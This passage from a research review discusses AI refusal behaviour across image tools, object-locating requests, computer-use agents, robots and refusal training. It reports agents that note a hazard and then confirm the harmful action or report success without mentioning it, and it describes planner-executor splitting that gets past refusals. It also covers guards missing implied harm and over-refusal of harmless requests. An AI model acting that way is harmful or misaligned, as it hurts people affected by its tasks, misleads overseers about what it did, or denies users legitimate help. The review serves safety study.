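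Evidence from longer conversations also suggests that length alone is not enough. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) placed up to 200,000 tokens of random text after AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent, to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract but only to about half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

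If extra text simply diluted the harmful request, refusal rates should have fallen in all of these models. Some refusals may have been unrelated to safety, as Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge, because the models were also losing the ability to do the tasks. Random text is also a poor substitute for tool results, which relate to the picture and may lead the model to engage with the task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a general effect of length than against an effect of relevant tool results.

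### Displaced focus

The other proposed cause is that describing what the tools found draws the model's attention away from safety. Takehi and colleagues looked at how answers began, using only requests that a model refused both with and without tools.

| How the refusal began | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| Safety concern | 25.8% | 10.3% |
| Description of the picture | 18.6% | 52.3% |

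Tools clearly changed how the models wrote their refusals. Comparing only refusals is fair, because compliant answers naturally devote more space to the task. But it also means that every answer in the table is safe, including the half that opened with a description. The shift could be stylistic, since a model that has just inspected a picture has findings to report. A stronger test would make the model begin with a description, or prevent it from doing so, and measure the change in refusals.

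Both explanations remain possible, but the evidence for context dilution is better because the researchers tested an intervention. A more general effect of having tools would also fit most of these results.

Image tools can also help a model notice danger. In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied hazards that are easy to overlook, such as a small warning label on a bottle. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a zoom tool without special training raised the share of hazards it identified from 32.5 to 39.7 percent, averaged over four kinds of setting. Training the model to zoom in on hazards raised the share to 90.9 percent. However, having the model review and correct its first answer reached 86.9 percent, so zooming may account for only a small part of that gain. The test measured whether the model pointed out a hazard, not whether it refused harmful requests. In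 the study by Takehi and colleagues, the models had often recognized the harm without any tools, so looking more closely could help them less.

### Locating something instead of answering a question

Some multimodal models can mark a spot in a picture with a point or a box, which other software can use to click a button or guide a robot. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests to mark an object as often as harmful questions. The study used 15,401 pairs of requests, each pair sharing a picture and a harmful purpose. One request in each pair asked a question, such as which object would serve the purpose, and the other asked the model to mark the object.

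The pairs cover three kinds of harm. The direct-harm set has 659 pairs in which a harmless picture becomes part of a harmful request. In another 14,578, the task is to say which person in an ambiguous scene fits a stereotype. The last 164 are based on reversed safety rules for robots, so the goal is to hurt someone or damage something.

| Refusal rate | Question: physical danger | Question: direct harm | Question: stereotypes | Locate: physical danger | Locate: direct harm | Locate: stereotypes |
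|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 93.6% | 88.9% | 39.6% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.7% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 39.6% | 45.3% | 42.3% | 12.2% | 1.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.4% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 3.7% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 20.1% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Average | 43.8% | 62.9% | 75.9% | 12.7% | 19.4% | 16.7% |

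Every model refused less often when asked to locate something. The average gap was 31 points for physical danger, 44 for direct harm and 59 for stereotypes. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the judge counted an empty answer or a mark on an irrelevant object as a refusal, even if the model had simply failed to find the target.

The wording of the two versions differed slightly because each model received location requests in the format it was trained on. But grammar probably doesn't explain the gap. Klerings and colleagues found that text models tend to refuse commands more often than other grammatical forms, while here the models refused commands less often than questions.

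Perhaps the models complied because a list of coordinates leaves no obvious place for a refusal. Shayegani and colleagues tested this with a system prompt that told the models not to help with harmful requests and let them return dummy coordinates as a refusal. They left out Molmo2, which doesn't accept system prompts. The prompt raised Claude's refusal of location requests about physical danger from 39.6 to 73.2 percent, and Qwen3-VL's refusal on the direct-harm set from 9.7 to 39.5 percent. VisionReasoner's refusal rate stayed at 3 percent or less on all three sets. All four models still refused location requests less often than questions on every set, so the lack of a place to refuse is at most part of the explanation.

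VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype set, this reasoning supported refusal in 64.5 percent of the location requests, but the model still marked a person in more than 99 percent of them.

### Over-refusal and the form of the training examples

Shayegani and colleagues report how often two of the models refused harmless requests, 300 similar to the direct-harm set and 300 similar to the stereotype set. With no system prompt, both models refused between 0 and 2.3 percent of them, whether the task was to answer or to locate. The high refusal rates on harmful questions therefore don't come from a general reluctance to answer.

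When Qwen3-VL has to locate something, it refuses less, and its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones less well. A rough signal detection estimate from these rates shows d' on the direct-harm set falling from about 3.7 for questions to 1.0 for location requests, while the criterion rises from 1.1 to 1.8. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on zero refusals of the harmless questions and three refusals of the harmless location requests. The blank image, by contrast, did not clearly change d' in half of the settings.

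The prompt with dummy coordinates made Qwen3-VL refuse more harmless requests, mostly questions. Its refusal rate rose from 0 to 43.7 percent on harmless questions similar to the direct-harm set, but only from 1.0 to 2.3 percent on harmless location requests.

Shayegani and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse in text and to locate objects from separate training examples, so the refusals don't carry over to object-locating tasks. They tested this by training Qwen3-VL on different mixtures of examples.

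| Training examples | Refusal of harmful location requests (three sets) | Refusal of harmful questions (three sets) | Over-refusal on MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.9–15.0% | 45.7–88.8% | 15.3% |
| Safety examples as questions only | 0–3.0% | 63.4–88.3% | 27.3% |
| Safety examples as location requests only | 71.3–94.2% | 84.8–96.3% | 55.0% |
| Both forms | 68.9–96.5% | 79.9–93.0% | 24.7% |

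MOSSBench is a separate set of harmless requests that include images and that models tend to refuse. All the trained versions also learned from ordinary location tasks.

Safety training on questions alone did not carry over to location requests, where refusal fell. Training on location requests raised refusal of both questions and location requests. The comparison is slightly uneven because the question-only mixture had 20 examples of refusal and the other had 100. But those 20 raised refusal of harmful questions on two of the three sets, so their small number doesn't fully explain the fall on location requests.

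Harmless examples were just as important for avoiding over-refusal. The mixture with both forms contained 120 refusals and 1,400 harmless requests for the model to answer. When the researchers removed the harmless examples from the mixture, the model refused nearly every harmful location request, but it also refused 68 percent of the harmless requests similar to the direct-harm set and all of those similar to the stereotype set.

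## Computer and robot agents when the harm is unstated

Most of the harmful requests discussed so far came from users who wanted something harmful. When the user means no harm, as with the manager's calendar entry, the danger comes from facts the user never mentions. Whether the agent stops depends on what it reads while working and whether it connects that information to the task.

### A booking that looks safe on every screen

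*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. In one case, a colleague asks an office agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The spa's page lists the session as taking place in a hot tub at 40 °C, but according to her client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

Write I for the user's instruction, o₁ to oₙ for the screens the agent sees, and harm( ) for whether a careful reader would conclude that carrying out the task hurts someone. Every scenario has to meet three conditions:

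harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false for every screen i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

The test has 150 rules, each combining a fact about a person, a fact about an item and a link between the two, such as a name on a booking. Each rule appears in four scenarios, with the personal fact in a different place each time, which makes 600 in total. One of those places is an e-mail that the agent has no reason to open, so the main results leave out the scenarios that use it. Each task takes the agent 10 to 12 steps in a webmail program and a booking site.

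Each scenario comes in five versions.

| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| Hazard on screen only | The two facts are on separate pages, and no one connects them |
| Benign twin | The water is at 32 °C, so the booking is safe |
| User states the hazard | One sentence in the user's instruction gives both facts |
| Requester states the hazard | The same sentence is in the colleague's e-mail, which the agent reads on screen |
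| User quotes the requester | The same sentence is in the user's instruction, as a quotation from the colleague |

The web pages in the four harmful versions are otherwise identical, character for character. To check that no single page revealed the harm, Zhou and colleagues showed pages to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked whether going ahead was safe. When shown all the pages, the model answered "stop" 88 to 92 points more often for the harmful version than for its twin. When it was shown only the page about the person or only the page about the item, the average difference was zero. Some item pages raised suspicion when the model had to choose between "proceed" and "stop", but leaving out the affected rules hardly changed the main result.

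The booking site's server records every page it sends and every booking the agent confirms. A program counts a run as harmful if the agent confirmed the dangerous booking, even if it also sent a warning. An agent can avoid harm by refusing, asking the user or choosing a safe alternative, so this measure is broader than a refusal rate. Two people reviewed 36 of the rules without seeing the labels. Neither would have carried out any harmful version as asked, and they would have completed the benign twin in 71 of 72 judgments.

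### How often agents confirm the harmful booking

The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models (from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families) caused harm in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs when the hazard was only on screen, and in 1.1 to 22.0 percent when the user stated it. They completed 91.8 to 99.6 percent of the matched benign tasks, so they could do the work and did not stop indiscriminately. The table shows some of the 17 configurations.

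| Model | Harm, hazard on screen only | Harm, user states the hazard | Benign twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek 1017 build, reasoning | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K3, reasoning | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
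| OpenCUA-32B | 82.2% | 71.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

Written reasoning reduced harm in all four models that ran both with and without it. OpenCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, hardly responded even when the user stated the hazard.

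The five proprietary configurations caused harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs, but three of them completed only 24.2 to 65.5 percent of the benign twins. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort mostly went back and forth between the same pages until it ran out of steps, so its low harm rate is not evidence of caution.

Claude Opus 5.5 named a risk in 90.3 percent of harmful runs and 16.0 percent of their safe twins. A rough signal detection estimate, which counts every run that avoids the requested booking as a refusal, suggests that Opus 5.5 distinguishes harmful bookings from safe ones better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning (d' of 3.8 versus 2.0). It also stops on weaker evidence (criterion of −1.1 versus 1.0). The estimates for Opus 5.5 are imprecise because it made no harmful bookings.

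### The same sentence on screen and in the instruction

Zhou and colleagues ran all the versions on two builds of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to test whether it matters where the agent reads about the hazard.

| Harmful bookings | V4.1, no reasoning | V4.1, reasoning | 1017 build, no reasoning | 1017 build, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one states the hazard | 78.0% | 51.9% | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| Requester states it, on screen | 58.3% | 16.4% | 54.7% | 7.4% |
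| User quotes the requester | 14.4% | 1.9% | 26.1% | 0.2% |
| User states it | 7.6% | 2.2% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Moving the requester's sentence from the e-mail into the user's instruction, as a quotation, lowered the harm rate by 7 to 44 percentage points. Whether the user quoted the sentence or stated the hazard directly changed the harm rate by at most 9 points.

The presence of certain words can't be the whole explanation for why the agent stopped, because then the sentence should have worked about equally well in both places. The sentence about Mei also has no obvious warning words, since neither "pregnant" nor "hot tub" suggests wrongdoing. Even when the user stated the hazard, no run stopped on the instruction alone. The agents first opened the item's page or the booking form, and stopped after the page confirmed what the user had said.

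Stating the hazard does not test wording alone, because it also adds information by connecting two facts that the agent would otherwise have to find and combine. Comparing the e-mail with the quotation avoids that problem, since both contain the same facts. But a user who passes on a warning may seem worried about it. The format also differs, because the agent receives the instruction as text but sees the e-mail only in a screenshot.

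A pilot study with shorter tasks and 30 earlier rules separated the effects of some of these changes. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning, the harm rate was 65 percent with the two facts on separate screens and 67 percent with both on one screen. It fell to 25 percent when the screen also included a sentence spelling out the conflict, and to 7 percent when the model received that sentence as text, still attributed to the page. Moving the sentence from screen to text had a clear effect in all three configurations tested.

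That result is somewhat surprising, because Li and colleagues found that multimodal models refuse a harmful request written in a picture nearly as often as a typed one. Perhaps text affects models more when it is the request they have to answer than when it is one line among many on the screen, as a warning in an e-mail is.

The agents also overlooked facts that had nothing to do with safety. The researchers replaced the danger in 47 rules with a limit such as a budget. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100 percent of runs without reasoning and 92.6 percent with reasoning. On the matching safety tasks, it caused harm in 82.3 percent of runs without reasoning and 52.6 percent with reasoning. Much of the failure therefore seems to be a general difficulty in applying what the agent has read on screen, though it applies safety facts somewhat more often than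 other facts.

### Recognizing the conflict and confirming anyway

The server sent the general-purpose models the page with the personal fact in at least 99.3 percent of the main runs, and the models could usually judge the danger. When shown the same pages and asked whether to proceed, models with reasoning answered "stop" for 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of the twins. Yet as agents they carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" for more than four fifths of the harmful tasks they carried out.

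Some agents wrote down the conflict while working and still confirmed the booking. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and called this a possible safety issue, but booked the scan anyway. The DeepSeek 1017 build with reasoning stated the conflict in 81 to 87 percent of its harmful runs, depending on which model judged the text. It then usually reported success without mentioning the problem. Across all runs with the hazard on screen, the same agent stopped and asked 52.3 percent of the time.

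Limited memory may be part of the reason. At each step, the agent received the current screenshot, the two before it and its earlier replies, but not its earlier reasoning. A fact from an e-mail several steps back might no longer be visible. To test this, Zhou and colleagues returned DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to the final page of its earlier runs and asked it whether to go ahead. When the personal fact was on that page, asking this lowered the harm rate from 64 to 37 percent in the model with reasoning. When the fact was in the earlier e-mail, the rate fell by only about 4 points, from just over 80 percent.

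Memory can't explain all of the harm, however. Even when the fact was on the booking form itself, 39 percent of the main runs with reasoning and 63 percent of those without it ended in harm.

### Desktop tasks with harmless instructions

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks with harmless instructions. In 159 of them, the danger is already present, for example in a website that steals passwords. In the other 141, the agent creates the danger as it works, for example by sending someone a document that contains login details. A single page or file in these tasks can reveal the danger, unlike the screens in the spa scenario.

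Each agent attempted every task three times, and most agents caused harm at least once in over 90 percent of the tasks. Two 2025 models had lower rates, with 73.0 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48.0 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Opus caused harm at least once in 144 tasks and all three times in 89, so between 36 and 42 percent of its attempts were harmful.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One task, exporting a confidential document to the user's own desktop to read offline, is labeled harmful because a notice in the document forbids copying.

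When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the agents caused much less harm. The agents may have responded to the malicious wording itself or to the change in meaning, since the user in the rewritten instructions wants the harm. The spa scenario offers a more controlled comparison because only one sentence was added.

When the two Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and Ding and colleagues suggest that safety checks rarely restart once work is under way. The agents in the booking tasks stopped later, about half the time at the booking form. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent can't recognize the danger in the spa booking until it has seen several pages.

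Splitting a task between two models can also hide its danger. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's harm rate rose from 73.0 to 92.7 percent when GPT-5 planned the task and Sonnet carried out the steps. Ding and colleagues then selected 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but not when GPT-5 did the planning. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9 percent of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1 percent when given the planner's complete list of steps instead. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had chosen tasks where Sonnet had already failed to refuse those plans three times. The gap is still large, though, and a list of clicks does conceal the purpose of the work.

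An earlier set, BLIND-ACT, covers a broader tendency to pursue a goal without considering whether it makes sense. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes its three kinds of task, with 30 of each. In the first kind, the instruction is harmless but the context is harmful. For example, the user asks the agent to post a file's text as a comment, and the file contains a threat. The second kind leaves out details that the agent may guess wrongly, and the third sets a contradictory or impossible goal.

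Across nine models, the agents showed an intention to go ahead blindly in 80.8 percent of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3 percent. On the 30 tasks with harmful context, the figures were 81.1 and 52.5 percent. Smaller models often showed the intention but failed at the task. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, showed it in 88.8 percent of all tasks and carried it out in 17.7 percent.

These rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behavior. The tasks also have no matching harmless versions for comparison, and the contradictory goals are often mistakes rather than harms.

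In both BLIND-ACT and OS-BLIND, some agents noticed a problem and continued. In one BLIND-ACT task, the user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but decided to proceed because the user had asked for it. In OS-BLIND, Claude 4.5 Opus copied an abusive message into its own notes and then e-mailed it as instructed.

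These examples show that the behavior occurs, but not how often. They also involve different failures. Sonnet 4 gave the user's wish as a reason to continue, while o4-mini acted against its own advice.

### Robots and the reason for a task

Many robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It cannot refuse in words, so a separate guard model may have to screen its instructions. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether two vision-language-action models and three guard models respond to the reason for a task.

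The experiment used five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, with harmful reasons attached. The robot's task, the objects and the scene stayed the same, and only the stated purpose varied. In one example, a cat likes to sit on the stove. In the implied version, the reader must work out that the heat will burn the cat. The direct version mentions the burn as a fact, and the blunt version gives it as the goal. A fourth version of similar length gives a harmless reason.

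The robot results below are for the model π0.5, with 175 runs per row. The guards screened 51 instructions per row, and two people labelled a sample of 50 per row.

| Reason for the task | Robot completes it | Llama Guard 3 flags it | WildGuard flags it | Qwen3Guard flags it | People see harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
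| Harm stated as fact | 96.6% | 33% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Harm announced as the goal | 95.4% | 92% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

The robot completed the task about equally often whatever reason it was given for the task. The second robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 19 of 20 tasks with the bare instruction but none of 560 when a reason was added, whether harmless or harmful. It failed because the instruction was longer, though an observer might mistake these failures for caution.

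The guards caught blunt requests but missed nearly all the implied ones, although people recognized the intent in 82 percent of the implied ones. Part of the gap comes from how the guards' thresholds were set. Karne and Balaji first set each guard to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat prompts, then tried thresholds based on 71 harmless robot instructions. When WildGuard was set to flag about 10 percent of those instructions, only 13 percent of runs with an implied harm ended with the task done and no flag.

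At that setting, WildGuard also flagged 5 of the 51 instructions with harmless reasons, close to the 10 percent that human annotators labelled harmful. It was then roughly as good as the annotators at telling implied harm from harmless reasons. Llama Guard 3 still missed 62 percent of the runs. Qwen3Guard missed 33 percent and flagged a quarter of the instructions with harmless reasons. WildGuard therefore failed largely because of its threshold, while the other two were also worse at telling implied harm from harmless reasons.

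Karne and Balaji conclude that guards respond to wording rather than harm, but their design can't fully establish this because the blunter versions also reveal more about what the user wants. The instructions that imply harm also differ in vocabulary from those that give harmless reasons. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order, separated the two with a near-perfect score of 0.97. A guard that caught the implied requests might therefore be picking up on vocabulary rather than detecting the harm. However, the classifier had an advantage over the guards because it learned from other instructions in the same set.

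The same caveat applies to the models' internal states. Simple classifiers could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly using the internal states of the language and image-reading models that the robot models were built from. After robot training, the classifiers' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 for implied harm, but by only 0.03 to 0.14 for bluntly stated harm. Vocabulary can't explain this drop because the text was the same before and after training. The robot models may still contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

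### Household hazards that only the camera shows

A general multimodal model can also control a robot by calling functions for movements such as picking up and placing an object, and it can refuse a task. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve of these models and eight vision-language-action models in 91 simulated household scenes. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should not carry them out.

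A program checks the state of the simulation after every step and records harm if, for instance, the door touches the cat. In a separate test without a robot, each model answered whether carrying out the instruction would be risky.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused as an agent | Failed at the task | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
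| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 35.2% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |
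| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 0.4% | 92.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 16.5% |

Every model judged more instructions risky than it refused, and the gap was large even for some of the newest models. But the models judged instructions only in hazardous scenes, so a model that called every instruction risky would have scored 100 percent.

Chang and colleagues sorted the scenes by how much the original instruction reveals about the hazard. The models refused 18.2 percent of the time when only the image showed the hazard, 28.5 percent when the instruction hinted at it, and 37.4 percent when the words alone made it clear. The three groups contain different scenes, so the type of harm may explain some of the difference. Placing medicine within a baby's reach, for example, looks less alarming than placing a knife on the baby. The models refused only 6.7 percent of the poisoning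 tasks.

The rewritten instructions are a better test because each scene appears in all four combinations of wording and framing. The wording change replaced the names of hazardous objects with vague descriptions, and the framing change added a sentence with a role and an everyday reason.

| Refusal, average of twelve models | No added reason | Role and everyday reason added |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 28.9% | 29.4% |
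| Vague descriptions | 24.6% | 27.9% |

Vague descriptions lowered refusal by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and the added reason raised it by 1.9. Both effects are small compared with the 16 to 24 point rise in compliance that work-like rewriting produced in three of the chat models Liu and colleagues tested. Adding a sentence changes a request less than rewriting it fully, and the camera shows the hazard whatever the user writes. The vague descriptions also had limited scope, because some original instructions gave no sign of the hazard to begin with, and the added reason often named the object again.

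The effect of vague object names varied by model. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still refused 92 to 100 percent of the scenes they had refused with the original names, while GPT-6 Luna refused 36 percent and Kimi K3 17 percent. The stronger models apparently identified the object from the image, while the weaker ones relied more on its name.

A language model also sorted the 1,224 harmful runs by the short notes the agents wrote after each action. In 48.7 percent of runs, the agent never mentioned the person, animal or object at risk, or never treated the hazard as dangerous. In 26.2 percent, it described the situation correctly but showed no sign of concern, and in 8.7 percent it described the situation incorrectly. In the remaining 16.3 percent, the agent saw a danger and went ahead, often while trying to work around it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, planned to keep clear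 of the cat but still hit it with the microwave door.

For Claude Fable 5.2, 67.6 percent of the harmful runs were of this last kind. It sometimes guarded against the wrong danger, such as by taking care not to touch a baby while placing medicine beside it. Because the agents wrote these notes after acting, a note that omits the hazard doesn't prove that the model missed it. In the image-tool experiments, too, models often recognized a harm and helped anyway.

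The vision-language-action models could decline a task only by holding still, and they almost never did. They caused less harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. Extra training on harmless versions of the tasks made π0.5 more capable, and its harm rate rose from 19.0 to 34.6 percent.

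## Training causes and remedies

Some of the reactions to words, phrasing and format described so far probably come from training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse through fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller set of examples. These examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and often harmless requests with answers. They don't mark which part of a request is harmful, so the model can also learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts.

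### Harmless parts of harmful examples

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but training a model to refuse the request also links refusal to the harmless phrases "create a video" and "can you help me", which they call refusal triggers.

To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the sanitized version. GPT-4o also rewrote each sanitized request into versions that resembled the original less and less. If training teaches a model to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a request, the model should refuse the versions closest to the original most often.

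| Harmless request | Llama 3, before training | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before training | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized training request | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The Llama 3 model is a version without safeguards, and the two models received slightly different refusal training. Both refused less often as requests became less similar to the training examples, as the explanation predicts. But the models refused even the least similar requests far more often than before training, so the effect extends well beyond close copies of those examples.

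In another run, the researchers balanced the refusals with about 22,000 general harmless examples, and the Llama 3 model then refused 95.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Those problems have little in common with harmful requests, so similarity can't be the whole explanation either. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to refuse, at least with this training method. After reinforcement learning, it refused none of the same problems.

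The best evidence for refusal triggers comes from changing the harmless training examples. When Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless examples built from the sanitized requests, the Llama 3 model refused 21.1 percent of ordinary user questions, compared with 57.2 percent when they used the 22,000 general ones. With examples built from the more distant rewrites, the refusal rates were 54.6 and 60.3 percent. A close match to the harmful examples therefore mattered more than the number of harmless ones.

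*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a related explanation. Throughout safety training, the model continues to treat harmful prompts and prompts that only look harmful as similar, so learning to refuse the first kind also makes it refuse the second. In the paper's experiments, the refusal rate for prompts that only looked harmful rose above 20 percent.

### How a question opens

A model can learn to treat even the first word of a request as a sign of whether the request is safe. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counted the opening words in VLGuard, a common set of safety training examples for models that read images. One question word opened more than 80 percent of the safe questions, while "share" opened only unsafe ones. A model could therefore predict many of the labels from a word that has almost nothing to do with harm.

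The researchers rewrote harmless questions to begin with "Share". Before training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.4 percent of each set, so the new opening doesn't cause refusals by itself. After the training, it refused 4.5 percent of the original questions and 91.8 percent of the rewritten ones. Hiding "Share" from the trained model also made it less likely to refuse.

However, the cue may be broader than one word. Starting with "Share" turns a question into a command, and text models tend to refuse commands more often. Hiding the word also removes the command, so neither test separates the effect of the word from the effect of the command.

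The same bias also made the trained model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of the unsafe questions in their original form, but that low rate made it look safer than it was.

Guard models may learn a similar habit. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that WildGuardMix, a training set for guards, contains 10,651 refusals in response to harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". The label is usually right, but training on these examples could teach a guard to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. This would be a serious weakness in a guard that monitors agents, since some agents refuse in writing and act anyway.

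### Changing the examples, the refusals or the goal

Xue and colleagues change the harmless examples, but another option is to change what the model learns to say when it refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* splits a typical training refusal into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reason that follows. It fine-tuned models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the refusals.

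| What the refusals in training contain | Llama-3.1-8B answers harmless lookalikes | Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests | Mistral-7B answers harmless lookalikes | Mistral-7B complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 1% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 3% | 56% | 5% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 75% | 4% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 3% | 69% | 4% |
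| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 83% | 6% |

The safe questions that resemble harmful ones come from XSTest, and the harmful requests come from AdvBench. A refusal might give a reason that names the act, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal, or only a general reason, such as that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

Between the first row and the last, Llama's d', the signal detection measure of how well it tells the two kinds of request apart, rises from about 1.8 to 2.6. Mistral's d' rises only from about 2.3 to 2.5, and most of the change comes from a higher refusal threshold. These estimates are rough because they depend on a few harmful requests and compare two differently written test sets.

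The stock statement seems to make Llama refuse more lookalikes partly because it is always the same. When the researchers instead put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 44 percent of the lookalikes, even though the phrase is not a refusal. With 15 different refusal statements, it answered 55 percent. A fixed opening may lead the model to choose a type of response before it has made much use of the request's content.

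The study also added the stock statement only to training examples that contained a particular keyword. Llama then answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88 percent, and 52 percent of those containing "steal", down from 64 percent. The result for "money" is less convincing because compliance fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the keyword, but also fell to 42 percent when the keyword was any of the other four words.

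A more radical option is to stop training the model to refuse. Chen and colleagues tested machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose its ability to produce certain material. One of their two methods, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of unsafe examples, while further training preserves its ordinary skills. After RMU, the model refused 7.6 percent of the harmless questions that began with "Share", compared with 91.8 percent after conventional training.

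The next table compares each remedy with the more usual training in the same study. The tests differ, so effect sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched harmless examples (Xue and colleagues, Llama 3) | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Reasons that name the act (*Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B) | 61% → 20% | 2% → 4% |
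| Unlearning (Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 68.7% → 18.1% | 14.3% → 17.7% |

All three greatly reduced over-refusal but somewhat increased harmful help. With the first, the model still refused most of OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 16.8 percent before any refusal training. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by keywords, which can miss a polite refusal or count a harmless apology as a refusal.

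Unlearning can make a model safer without teaching it to refuse. On VLGuard's unsafe questions, the RMU model refused only 4.8 percent of the time and gave irrelevant answers 94 percent of the time. Irrelevant answers prevent harm in a chat, but the user doesn't learn that the request was a problem. An agent with tools could do damage by taking an irrelevant action, though the study didn't test this.

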